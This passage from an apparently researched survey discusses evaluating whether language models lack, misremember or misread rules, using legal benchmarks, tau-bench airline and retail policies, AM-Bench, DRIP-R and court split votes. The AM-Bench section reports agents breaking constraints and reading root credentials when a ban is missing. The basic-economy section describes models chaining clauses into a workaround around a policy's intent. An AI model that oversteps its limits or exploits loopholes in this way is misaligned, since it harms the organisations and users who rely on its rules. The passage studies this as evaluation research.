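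This half-knowledge led to confident mistakes. In one case, GPT-3 was not given the statute and stated that a subparagraph on dependents covered brothers and sisters. That subparagraph actually covers children and their descendants, and the next one covers siblings. In another case, GPT-3 had the text and correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother, but then confused the subparagraph on stepparents with the one on parents. The two mistakes look alike, but only the first could have come from not knowing the rule.

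*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on a larger scale. Its Bar Exam QA dataset has about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from real and practice bar exams, each with a passage that supports the answer. Its Housing Statute QA dataset has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in particular US jurisdictions, paired with the relevant statutes.

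| Questions | Model | No passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 57.4% |
| Bar exam | Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | 68.8% |
| Bar exam | GPT-4o mini | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Housing | Llama 3 8B | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Housing | GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o mini gained 30 points on housing and 13 on the bar exam. The larger gain on housing makes sense because a housing question mostly asks what the law provides, whereas a bar question also requires applying the law to a set of facts. Without the statutes, GPT-4o mini did no better than chance on housing.

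Some of the bar-exam gain may not come from learning the rule. The passages for the practice exams are explanations from the answer key, so they may reveal the answer along with the law. An evaluator who reuses these questions should replace the explanations with the rule alone. The real exam questions had already appeared in a public training set, so a model may remember the answers.

Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with passages that a search system had found. These raised its housing score to 71.7% but left its bar-exam score almost unchanged, at 50.2%. The search system placed a correct passage among its top ten results for 69% of housing questions but only 14% of bar questions. A model can therefore be right that it needs to look up a rule and still fail because the search doesn't find it. To check whether the model needed the rule, an evaluator should supply the correct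 rule directly and test the search separately.

GPT-3.5 misstated the rule in one bar question without any sign that the rule needed checking. In the question, a newspaper printed true statements about rumors surrounding a woman's birth, and she sued for invasion of privacy. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to reason about the question to improve the search, and it wrote that truth was a valid defense. The correct passage says that truth is no defense to a claim for publicly disclosing private facts.

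### Agents without their policy

The same comparison works for agents that take actions. τ-bench, the 2024 forerunner of τ³, tested GPT-4o with the written policy removed from its instructions. Success fell slightly on the retail tasks and much more on the airline tasks. Common sense is probably enough for many retail tasks, whereas an airline's rules on fares and baggage are harder to guess. A withheld rule is therefore a good test only if it is too arbitrary to guess with common sense.

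Scoring can also hide the effect of removing the policy. τ-bench counted an empty response as a success on tasks where the right outcome was to change nothing. An agent without the policy could pass such a task by doing nothing, so passing isn't evidence that it knew the rule.

An agent can also be unaware of a rule that it could look up. In HANDBOOK.md, a 2026 benchmark by Surge AI, agents carry out 65 office tasks under company rules, such as one requiring a manager to approve expenses above $5,000. According to Notes by Lex's *LLM Agents Do Not Reliably Follow Company Policies*, the handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages, and the agent has to find the handbook and then the relevant rules. Surge AI reports that even the best models fail most of the tasks. Logs of which pages each agent opened would help to separate agents that lacked the rule because they never opened the right page from agents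 that read the rule and ignored it.

### AM-Bench: finishing the job and breaking the rule

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, provide the largest recent comparison. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report, and gave each a complete version and six incomplete ones. The incomplete versions affect one of three kinds of information, and make it either ambiguous or missing:

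- **The goal** is the required result. One complete task asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary", and the missing version names the file without saying what to produce.
- **The context** includes the inputs and sources. A sales-report task specifies which source is authoritative. The ambiguous version refers only to available sources, and the missing version also omits how to submit the report.
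- **The constraints** are limits on what the agent may do. A meeting-scheduling task forbids opening certain protected files. The ambiguous version forbids only "clearly" secret material, and the missing version drops the ban.

The researchers ran five models with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They recorded whether the agent finished the task and, separately, whether it obeyed the constraints in the complete version. A run succeeded only if the agent did both.

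With complete information, agents finished 77.0% of runs, obeyed the constraints in 98.7% and succeeded in 76.5%. The incomplete versions gave these results:

| Information affected | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
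| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

A missing goal usually stops agents from finishing a task, but they finished about as often without the constraints as with them. Every run that finished without the constraints broke one. In a task about creating cloud storage, GLM-5.3 running in the Codex harness finished all three runs with the constraint included and all three with it missing. It read the account profile and a packet of root credentials only when the constraint was missing. The finished work can therefore look normal even when the agent broke a rule while doing it.

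The figure of zero successes probably exaggerates the effect of not knowing a rule, because the missing-constraint version of the scheduling task also encourages the agent to break it. That version tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which invites it to open the files that the complete version protects. Huang and colleagues also removed warnings from the descriptions of the tools that open those files. A cleaner version would delete the ban and change nothing else that bears on the agent's choice.

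It is also unclear how often an agent should have asked. If nothing in the task suggests that a file is off limits, an agent has little reason to suspect a missing rule, and one that checked before every step would be tiresome to use. A fair test of source attribution needs some sign that a rule exists. For example, the shoe shop's policy could contain the phrase "unused, as defined in the staff handbook", without the model being given the handbook. A model that decides the case without mentioning the handbook has overlooked a detectable gap. Cases with no such sign are still worth running, but they measure how cautious an agent is.

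Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped:

Estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked for information and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the same agent's average success on the complete version. By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraint is missing, because few agents asked. Even 3.2% may be too high, because the estimate assumes that any question brings back all the missing information and ignores rules the agent broke before asking.

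The count of questions is a flawed measure of source attribution. It includes only requests to the user or whoever controls the agent, so an agent that searched the available files for a policy would get no credit, even though looking up the rule is the right remedy. As in the Colorado study, it also doesn't check whether the agent asked for the right thing. The count also depends heavily on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. An evaluator should keep the harness fixed when comparing models.

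When constraints are ambiguous, some failures may reflect reasonable readings of the rule, as with the disputed booking clause in τ³. An agent told to avoid "clearly" secret material might reasonably open a file described as needed for the final submission, but the scoring still applies the stricter ban from the complete version.

### Why invented rules are the cleanest test

An evaluator can prevent a model from relying on memory by inventing the rule. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes from made-up words. One statute defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or "parkinse", and defines each of those terms in its own subsection. A "parkinse" includes any "portle". The researchers told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether the subsection defining "soultratessly" applied to her. GPT-3 incorrectly answered yes.

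With no examples, GPT-3 scored 78% on statutes of this size, where guessing would score 50%. Missing text and false memories of the law don't explain the errors, because GPT-3 had the whole statute and couldn't have seen it before. Rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference overall, so the legal layout wasn't the main problem either.

Two solved examples raised GPT-3's score from 78% to 100%, which suggests that the remaining errors were not capability failures. The examples concerned a different part of the statute, so they added nothing to the rule, but they may have shown GPT-3 what the question meant by "applicable". Accuracy had already varied between 52% and 77% across seven wordings of the question, and in 97% of the errors on one large group of statutes, GPT-3 said that a provision applied when it didn't. On larger statutes, accuracy with examples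 was still only 81%, which is better evidence of a real limit in GPT-3's reasoning. An evaluator should check that the model understands the question before calling an error a capability failure.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues always supplied the invented statutes. Withholding them would add cases in which no model could know the answer, so the only correct diagnosis would be that the model needs the statute. Supplying the text again would show whether looking it up solves the problem.

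Altering a real rule is a useful variation. If the usual return period is 30 days, the evaluator can write a policy that allows 23 and use shoes that arrived 25 days ago. A model that has the policy and still grants the refund may be relying on what it learned about other shops. The prompt should make clear that the altered policy is in force. Otherwise a model could reasonably treat the unusual number as a possible mistake, which adds a new source of uncertainty.

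Invented rules sacrifice some realism. Nonsense words signal that the model can't know the rule, so it might learn to report missing knowledge whenever it sees one. Including the same words in versions that supply the definition would expose this habit. Made-up statutes are also much simpler than real ones, and they have no purpose or history that could make their meaning debatable. Most importantly, a model can't misremember an invented rule, so one that does well on "rolang" may still confidently recite the wrong subparagraph of the tax code.

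A fictional shop's handbook is a good compromise because it can use ordinary words and still contain arbitrary details, such as the two-hour limit on indoor wear. The evaluator should first run the cases without the handbook. If models do much better than guessing, the rule is too easy to predict. A smaller set of real rules can then test for false memories, provided the evaluator checks what each model remembers.

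None of the with-and-without comparisons described here gives a model credit for saying that it doesn't know the rule. Blair-Stanek and colleagues forced a choice between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues scored only the chosen option. *LegalBench* tests whether models can state or apply rules, but gives no credit for admitting ignorance. The τ-bench test measured success, and AM-Bench counts requests but doesn't require the model to give a cause. These experiments can show that a model lacked a rule, but not whether the model could recognize that. Adding "I need to see the rule" as an answer option would help, as long as the evaluator offers it both with and without the rule, because a model that chooses it even when the prompt contains the full rule is just being cautious.

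## Checking whether a written policy settles the case

An evaluator can test whether a model lacked a rule by giving it the rule, but only if the rule settles the case. If it doesn't, the evaluator can mistake a dispute over how to interpret the rule for a capability failure.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* describes a run in which this could easily happen. The run comes from τ²-bench, the predecessor of the τ³ customer-service benchmark. A simulated airline customer complained about a delayed flight. The policy let the agent offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 concluded that it had to change the reservation first, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the gold answer. It scored zero because the gold answer left the flights unchanged, and the benchmark compares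 the airline's database after the run with the one that the gold answer would produce.

A scorer with one fixed answer always returns a verdict, but the verdict isn't necessarily valid, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out. Comparing databases can also miss real mistakes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports two runs on τ²'s retail tasks that earned full marks although the agent had changed a customer's address without first getting confirmation. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited nine policy-based benchmarks and found that they could reject answers the policy supported and accept incomplete ones. Correcting the reference answers and the scoring changed the measured differences between models, with the models' responses unchanged.

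*PolicyBank* (2026) separates execution failures from failures that arise because the written policy differs from what the organization really requires. It proposes an agent that refines its reading of the policy using feedback from developers. This works if the developers already know what they want, but if they have never considered the case, someone has to decide it before the agent has anything to learn.

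### Four tests for each clause

In the September 2026 audit of τ²-bench, Hongliu Cao of the travel-technology company Amadeus began with the policy text, before looking at any results. Cao applied four tests to each clause. They work equally well on a shoe shop's returns policy:

| Test | Question | Possible gap in the shop's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | Nothing about shoes received as a gift |
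| Boundary | Does it settle the edge cases? | No indication whether a parcel posted on day 30 is in time |
| Composition | Do the applicable clauses fit together in only one way? | Sale shoes allow exchange but not refund, and nothing prevents a customer from exchanging them for full-price shoes and returning those |
| Assumption | Does it depend on something unstated? | No definition of "unused" |

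A clause that fails any test is a candidate gap. Cao then examined the tasks that models had failed. Cao counted a gap as affecting a task if the agent had relied on a particular clause that was ambiguous or didn't cover the situation, and a competent human agent could have defended the same decision.

Cao excluded tasks whose gold answer was wrong under every reading of the policy, because correcting the answer fixes them. If the gold answer follows from one of several defensible readings, the remedy is to clarify the policy or accept more than one answer.

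The audit sorts gaps into five kinds and lists 17 gaps, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy:

| Kind of gap | What is wrong | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy is silent on a situation | Whether cancelling and rebooking counts as a forbidden modification | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary condition | Whether a customer who wants to keep a delayed booking can get a certificate | 6 |
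| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something the policy never defines | When the "last 24 hours" for free cancellation begin | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but the policy doesn't specify whether an agent may apply them in sequence | Whether upgrading a ticket makes its flights changeable | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory guidance | None that met the definition | 0 |

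The only candidate for the last kind concerned travel insurance. Cao excluded it because the task's gold answer was wrong under any reading.

At a real airline, not all of these gaps would be interpretive disputes. The staff manual would probably specify when the 24 hours begin, so an agent that didn't know would be missing rule knowledge. τ²-bench has no such manual. An evaluator who wants to use such a gap as a dispute should tell the model that it has the complete policy. Otherwise, the model could reasonably attribute its uncertainty to not having seen the full rules.

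### The basic-economy upgrade

One of the compositional gaps involves the cheapest class of ticket. In one task, Ivan Rossi has a basic-economy booking for three people from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami, and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. He doesn't ask for an upgrade but will accept one if the agent tells him that his ticket is basic economy. Three provisions matter:

1. Nobody can modify basic-economy flights.
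2. Every reservation, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights".
3. Customers can modify other reservations if they keep the same origin, destination and type of trip.

The second provision allows an agent to upgrade Rossi to economy without changing his flights. The reservation would then no longer be basic economy, so the agent could move him to the nonstop flight under the third provision. Each step follows the rules, but together they achieve what the first provision forbids.

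Whether this is allowed depends on whether a reservation keeps its basic-economy restrictions after an upgrade, which the policy doesn't specify. The words "without changing the flights" don't settle it, because they may require anyone who upgrades to keep the original flights, or they may just distinguish an upgrade from a flight change.

GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 concluded that an upgrade would make the flights changeable, while Kimi K2 Thinking concluded that the restriction would still apply and refused. The gold answer is to upgrade first and then change the flights. In another task, a customer with a basic-economy ticket and a family emergency asks for a refund, then a new date, then insurance. The gold answer there is to refuse everything, and GPT-5 and Kimi each failed one run because they tried the upgrade. τ² therefore scored the upgrade as correct in one task and wrong in the other,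 under the same clause.

Anthropic had already noticed the same gap while testing Claude Opus 4.5. The system card, which documents the model's pre-release tests, describes the workaround as reaching an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it "insightful (and legitimate)". A single gold answer is hard to defend when one company describes the same behavior in both ways.

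The system card also reports that the model stopped using the workaround when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any route to a modification. This is evidence that the model was responding to the gap in the wording.

Anthropic then corrected the airline tasks. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other errors in setup and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the change. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models.

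### How much the gaps affected scores

Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 four times each on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, for a total of 1,968 runs. Five of the 17 gaps affected seven airline tasks. The other 12 gaps are based on the policy text alone.

Models succeeded in 37% of runs on the affected tasks, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks. The last column below, calculated from the audit's results for each task, leaves out the two affected tasks whose gold answer was a certificate for a delayed flight.

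| Model | 43 other tasks | Seven affected tasks | Five affected tasks, without the certificate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 32.1% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48.3% | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40.7% | 35.7% | 45.0% |
| All three | 51.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

GPT-5 did best on the other tasks but lost the most on the affected ones, dropping 32.4 percentage points compared with about five for each of the other models. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have lost the least. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to tasks with wrong gold answers, where skill doesn't help either.

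The two certificate tasks, on which only one of 24 runs succeeded, account for nearly all of the overall difference. Without these two tasks, the success rate on affected tasks is 50%, almost the same as on the others, and Kimi and Mistral do better on the affected tasks than on the rest. GPT-5 still scores 19.5 points lower on the affected tasks, but that figure comes from only 20 runs.

The certificate clause is probably not a real dispute either. The gold answers treated a change or cancellation as optional, but the most natural reading of "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation" is that it must come first. When τ²'s maintainers revised the benchmark, they classified both answers as incorrect and removed the certificates. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline tasks, also lists certificates issued without the required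 preconditions as contradicting the policy. Cao argues that the maintainers' change of mind is evidence of ambiguity, since a trained annotator wouldn't have misread a clear clause. But annotators make mistakes, and one person's judgment that a reading is defensible isn't enough to tell a mistake from a dispute.

Some failures on the affected tasks also had nothing to do with the policy gaps. Seven of Kimi's runs on the certificate tasks ended early, nearly all because of repeated tool errors. In one of the other tasks, Mistral twice offered compensation based on a customer's false claim to have gold membership. An evaluator has to check each run before attributing a failure to the policy, because the run may have failed for a reason unrelated to the policy's flaw.

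The comparison is also biased because a task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed, while the other 43 tasks may include some that every run passed. This would make the affected tasks look harder even if the gaps had no effect.

Consistency between runs is a weak guide to where the gaps are. Results varied more between runs on the affected tasks, with an average variance of 0.110 compared with 0.068 on the others (four identical results give 0 and an even split gives 0.25). But one of the certificate tasks failed in all 12 runs, so its variance was 0.

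### Why no retail task was affected

The retail policy also has two gaps. One is that it doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel or return an order after modifying it. Neither gap affected any of the 1,368 retail runs. Cao attributes this to the retail software, which changes the status of a modified order and then rejects most further changes. The airline software leaves more to the agent. According to the airline policy, it doesn't check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. With only two policies to compare, Cao couldn't separate the effect of stricter software from that of simpler rules.

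The software's protection is incomplete, since *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found that agents could still change the address on a modified order. When the software blocks an action, it prevents a wrong outcome but doesn't show whether the agent understood that the policy was unclear. A test of source attribution should therefore include direct questions about the policy, or use software that permits every action allowed under a reasonable reading.

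### Fixing the task or fixing the policy

τ³ changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. If the two sets were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1.6%. That provides some outside support for the audit, though both efforts would tend to find tasks that models often failed. The release announcement, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, credits many of the changes to outside audits and to suggestions from developers, including Anthropic.

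Sierra left the wording of both policies unchanged but changed the simulated customers' instructions in the two basic-economy tasks. Rossi now asks to upgrade and then change flights, and the other customer refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. The two tasks in τ³ thus still have opposite answers under the same clause, which Cao considers the strongest evidence that the clause is ambiguous.

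The original pair of tasks, from τ², is better evidence. A simple rule that lets an agent use the upgrade only if the customer asks for it could justify both of τ³'s answers, and Cao's proposed amendment is a rule of this kind. In τ², neither customer asked for the workaround, but the gold answers still differed.

Sierra's changes make the two tasks fairer, but they don't settle what the clause means. The question will come up again whenever a new task includes a customer who would accept an upgrade but hasn't asked for one. Adding a sentence to the policy would settle all such tasks. An evaluator who needs disputed cases can use the unclear wording as it is, then add the sentence to turn a disputed case into a settled one.

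### DRIP-R: returns with no single right answer

The gaps in τ² are accidental, but Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues built *DRIP-R* around such gaps. They used GPT-4.1 to find ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, and two human experts checked the results. One clause requires most returned products to be in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. Another requires tags, seals and packaging to be intact, but doesn't specify whether a single missing tag rules out a refund or only reduces it.

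A language model then wrote 500 return requests, each with two or three products and at least one ambiguity. The researchers narrowed these to 40 tasks and combined each with 10 simulated customers who differed in personality and background, producing 400 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent talks to the customer and uses the shop's software until the case ends in one of seven outcomes: full refund, partial refund, gift card, denial, replacement, escalation to a human agent, or the customer giving up.

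The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B. The models all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios and reached four different outcomes in 13.3%. If each model had picked at random from the overall mix of outcomes, all four would have agreed in about 1.5% of scenarios.

Each model's answers also often changed between runs. On 98 scenarios that each model handled three times, pairs of runs agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 46.7% for Qwen, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for GPT-OSS. Agreement between pairs of models is a fairer comparison for these figures than the 4.2%, because two runs agree by chance far more often than four. GPT-4.1 agreed with GPT-5 in 21.1% of scenarios and with Qwen in 41.7%, so two runs of GPT-5 agreed about as often as runs of two different models.

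Agreement is low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They had one model resolve each of 60 candidate tasks three times, then kept the 35 on which its outcome varied and added five on which it didn't. The results therefore can't show how often ordinary return requests lead to disagreement.

Agents can also read the policy the same way and reach different outcomes. Under Amazon's policy, a customer with an eligible product can get a refund, a replacement or an exchange, so two agents who agree that the shoes are "unused" may choose different remedies. Agents can even label the same decision differently. In one example from the paper, an agent accepts one product out of three and records a full refund, which another agent might reasonably record as a partial refund.

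In an additional test, the researchers paired τ²'s airline tasks with a policy based on Ryanair's and ran each of 100 scenarios three times. GPT-5's outcome varied between runs in 46 scenarios, but in only 23 after they merged labels with nearly the same meaning.

The simulated customers also added variation, because they could respond differently in each run. Agents assigned a direct personality denied more requests than agents assigned a very helpful one, although both had the same policy. To isolate disagreement about the policy, an evaluator should give every model the same written case and ask a narrower question, such as whether the shoes count as "unused".

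### What people thought the shop might do

For 10 of the tasks, human annotators marked every outcome that a customer-service agent might plausibly choose. The paper reports two annotators in its main text but three in its appendix. They found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per task, and never just one. Their lists matched exactly only 10% of the time. On average, two annotators' lists shared 46% of the outcomes that either had marked.

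This shows that the models' disagreement isn't simply a failure to find an obvious answer. It is weaker evidence that people interpret the policy differently, because the annotators judged what an agent might do, which is broader than what the policy allows. Escalation, for example, is plausible for almost any difficult request. The instructions also told annotators to reason conditionally where information was missing, so they could list both a refund and a denial because the description left out a fact, even if they agreed on what the policy meant.

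Some of the ambiguities could also be gaps in knowledge of the rules. For example, one clause mentions charges for certain Luxury Stores items without saying which items. Amazon may well have a list, and an evaluator would have to rule that out before using such a task as an example of an interpretive dispute.

### Replacing each ambiguity with a fixed rule

DRIP-R's main set has no unambiguous controls, so it can't show whether the models would have agreed under a clearer policy. An experiment in the appendix comes close to testing this. The researchers ran 80 of the scenarios in three versions:

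- The agent received the original policy.
- It also received an additional policy with a definite rule for each ambiguity.
- It received constraints in its prompt that dictated how to resolve the request.

An AI judge scored the conversations on a five-point scale. Adding definite rules raised the average score for policy adherence by 0.26. Other aspects of quality also improved on average, and scores rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and aspect. Dictating resolutions worked less well than adding rules. The researchers attribute this to agents having to reach decisions that contradicted their own reasoning.

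The improvement is consistent with ambiguity having caused some of the original problems. But policy adherence scores could also have risen because the judge checked whether the policy text supported the agent's statements and decision, and the added rules gave agents more text to rely on. A more direct measure would be whether the four models began to reach the same outcome. Agreement should have risen sharply if the rules settled the cases; otherwise, something other than the policy's wording was dividing the models. The reported results include only quality scores, so they don't show how often the models agreed.

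The 80 pairs could still serve as matched item families, since the customer and products stay the same and only the policy changes.

### Accepting more than one outcome

Cao recommends that benchmarks accept several outcomes where the policy allows more than one, and that they report scores on those tasks separately from the rest. Accepting several outcomes would stop a benchmark from penalizing defensible decisions, but it can make the test too easy. If DRIP-R accepted an average of 4.1 of its seven outcomes per task, a program that chose at random would be right about 59% of the time.

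It would also give full credit to a model that missed the problem. An agent that confidently tells Rossi he can upgrade and switch flights would pass, and so would one that confidently refuses, even though neither has recognized that the airline needs to decide. An agent that recognizes this and refers the question to a supervisor would pass only if the evaluator had listed referral as an accepted outcome. Under τ²'s single gold answer for Rossi's task, that agent would fail.

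Counting referrals wouldn't show the source of a model's doubt either. About 16% of DRIP-R's conversations ended in escalation, but the reason could be an unclear policy, a missing fact or an angry customer. Neither τ² nor DRIP-R requires the model to identify the policy as the source of its doubt. DRIP-R's agents explain each decision and may mention a conflict in the policy, but none of the reported model scores separately measures whether they noticed one.

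Annotators of a small sample of DRIP-R's conversations judged, among other things, whether the agent had used discretion because the policy was unclear. An evaluator could ask the same about every explanation and check that the agent identified the right clause. The test set would also need cases that the policy clearly settles, to catch agents that always blame the wording.

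## Using expert disagreement to label a rule as contested

In Cao's audit of τ²-bench, one person decided which readings of the policy a competent agent could defend. Having several competent people apply the same rule to the same facts can give stronger evidence of a dispute over the rule's meaning. If they reach different answers because they read the rule differently, the evaluator can label the rule as contested for that case. The label depends on the case as well as the rule, because "unused" may be contested for shoes worn one evening on the carpet but not for shoes worn to work for three weeks.

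### What the label claims

A rule is contested when competent interpreters disagree about it, even if a right answer exists. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued in *Hard Cases* (1975) that one side usually has a right to win even when no rule clearly settles a lawsuit, and that the judge's job is to find the answer that fits best with the principles behind the rest of the law. He imagined a judge called Hercules with the superhuman skill and patience to always find it. Dworkin often used the example of an 1889 New York case in which a grandson murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the majority refused him the inheritance because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges disagreed about what the law already required, whereas on Hart's account a court in the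 penumbra has to make a choice.

An evaluator doesn't have to decide whether Dworkin is right. Even if "unused" has one correct application to the shoes on the carpet, staff at two branches disagree about what it is, and the help-desk model has no authority to overrule either of them. It should still refer the question. Dworkin's view does matter for scoring, because a model that argues for one reading may be right. It should get credit as long as it also reports that competent readers dispute the point.

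Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, define a hard legal question in nearly the same way, as one on which competent legal experts are likely to disagree. They correctly infer from this definition that such a question has no uncontroversial correct answer to test a model against. They also write that hard questions have no ground truth at all, but disagreement can't establish this stronger claim.

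Experts can also disagree without any of them doubting their own reading. Garner's *Ambiguity in Law* describes a familiar sequence in which a trial court finds that a text unambiguously means one thing, an appeal court that it unambiguously means another, and the highest court that it unambiguously means a third. A survey of the judges' confidence would find no uncertainty, although the text is plainly in dispute. Garner treats persistent disagreement among careful readers as evidence that a text supports more than one serious reading, but not as proof, because judges and lawyers can be wrong.

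### Votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Court votes make attractive labels because experts cast them in real cases and often publish their reasons. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Their dataset, SV-ECHR, covers about 11,000 cases. Judges vote separately on each article of the Convention that an applicant invokes, which gives 17,604 case-article pairs. The judges split on only about 7% of these pairs. In roughly 60% of the split votes in the court's seven-judge Chambers, a single judge dissented.

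The true share of contested questions could be well above 7%. Cases covered by well-established case law go to three-judge Committees, which must be unanimous under the Convention, so their decisions can't reveal disagreement. Small panels can also agree by chance on a contested rule. If 30% of all qualified judges would take the minority view of a rule, three judges picked at random will all agree 37% of the time, and seven will all agree 8% of the time.

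Xu and colleagues classify the many reasons judges can disagree. Some reasons lie in the case. The law may support several interpretations (which they call normative uncertainty), the facts may be long or inconsistently described, or the social and political context may have no settled legal treatment. Other reasons lie in the judges, such as mistakes, legal training and personal values. The law and a judge's views can also change over time. Only normative uncertainty clearly matches an interpretive dispute, but the categories overlap. For example, the court gives extra protection to "vulnerable" applicants, but the Convention doesn't define the word, so a disagreement about an applicant's social position can also be a disagreement about meaning.

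The researchers looked for features that went with more evenly divided votes, which have higher entropy:

| Feature of the case | What it stands for | Average entropy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable applicant | Social and political context | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Defending state with a high democracy score | Social and political context | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Chosen by the court as a "key case" | Normative uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.48 |
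| Heard by the 17-judge Grand Chamber | Differences in values | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the social and political context, but the table doesn't support that so firmly. "Key case" is a poor measure of unclear law, because the court chooses its key cases afterwards and, according to experts they consulted, may prefer those on which the judges agreed. The result for vulnerable applicants may not be statistically significant, because the reported t-value of −1.89 would normally give a p-value of about 0.06, not the reported 0.006. Average entropies near 0.5 are possible only if the calculation leaves out unanimous votes, which have an entropy of zero. The comparison therefore covers only how evenly judges divide once they disagree, and can't show what makes them disagree.

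Xu and colleagues also trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict the court's decisions. It did worse on split votes (F1 of 0.54) than on unanimous ones (0.69). Among the split cases, though, a case's difficulty for the model was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided (a correlation of −0.07).

Training LegalBERT on the share of judges who voted each way, instead of only the outcome, barely brought its probabilities closer to the judges' votes in split cases. The average gap fell from 41.0 to 40.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Making all its predictions less confident reduced that gap to 28.3 but increased the gap in unanimous cases from 25.1 to 37.2. So a model that is less sure of everything can appear to recognize disputes if the test contains only disputed cases. LegalBERT is far weaker than current models, but testing them only on disputed cases would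 create the same problem.

### American appeals decided by two votes to one

US federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three judges. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built a dataset from 500 of these courts' decisions in which one judge dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told it to change the names, make both sides' arguments equally strong and not hint at who had won. They then asked each of three models 20 times which party should prevail in each case, with settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as possible. They counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

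| Model | Unstable on | Agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to the arguments or interests. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than "necessary", and the models' answers on that point varied between runs.

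Instability is a bad detector of legal disputes. Judges split on all 500 questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wavered on only 53. The three models also wavered on largely different questions, though all three wavered on 24, compared with about 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. The experiment included no unanimous appeals for comparison, so it can't show that models waver more when the law is contested.

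Suttle and Lillis tested newer models on 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When 20 model configurations received only the facts and the legal question, they gave their more common answer 71% to 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, even though the judges had disagreed in every case. In a separate test with arguments for both sides, reversing the order of the parties changed which party the model chose in 11% to 58% of trials. The order has no legal significance, so those changes are not evidence of a dispute about the law.

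The summaries of the 500 appeals each give two equally strong arguments, so a model can tell from the format that the question is debatable. If someone reuses the appeals, any uncontested controls would need the same format, with the best available argument for the side that clearly loses.

### What a vote leaves out

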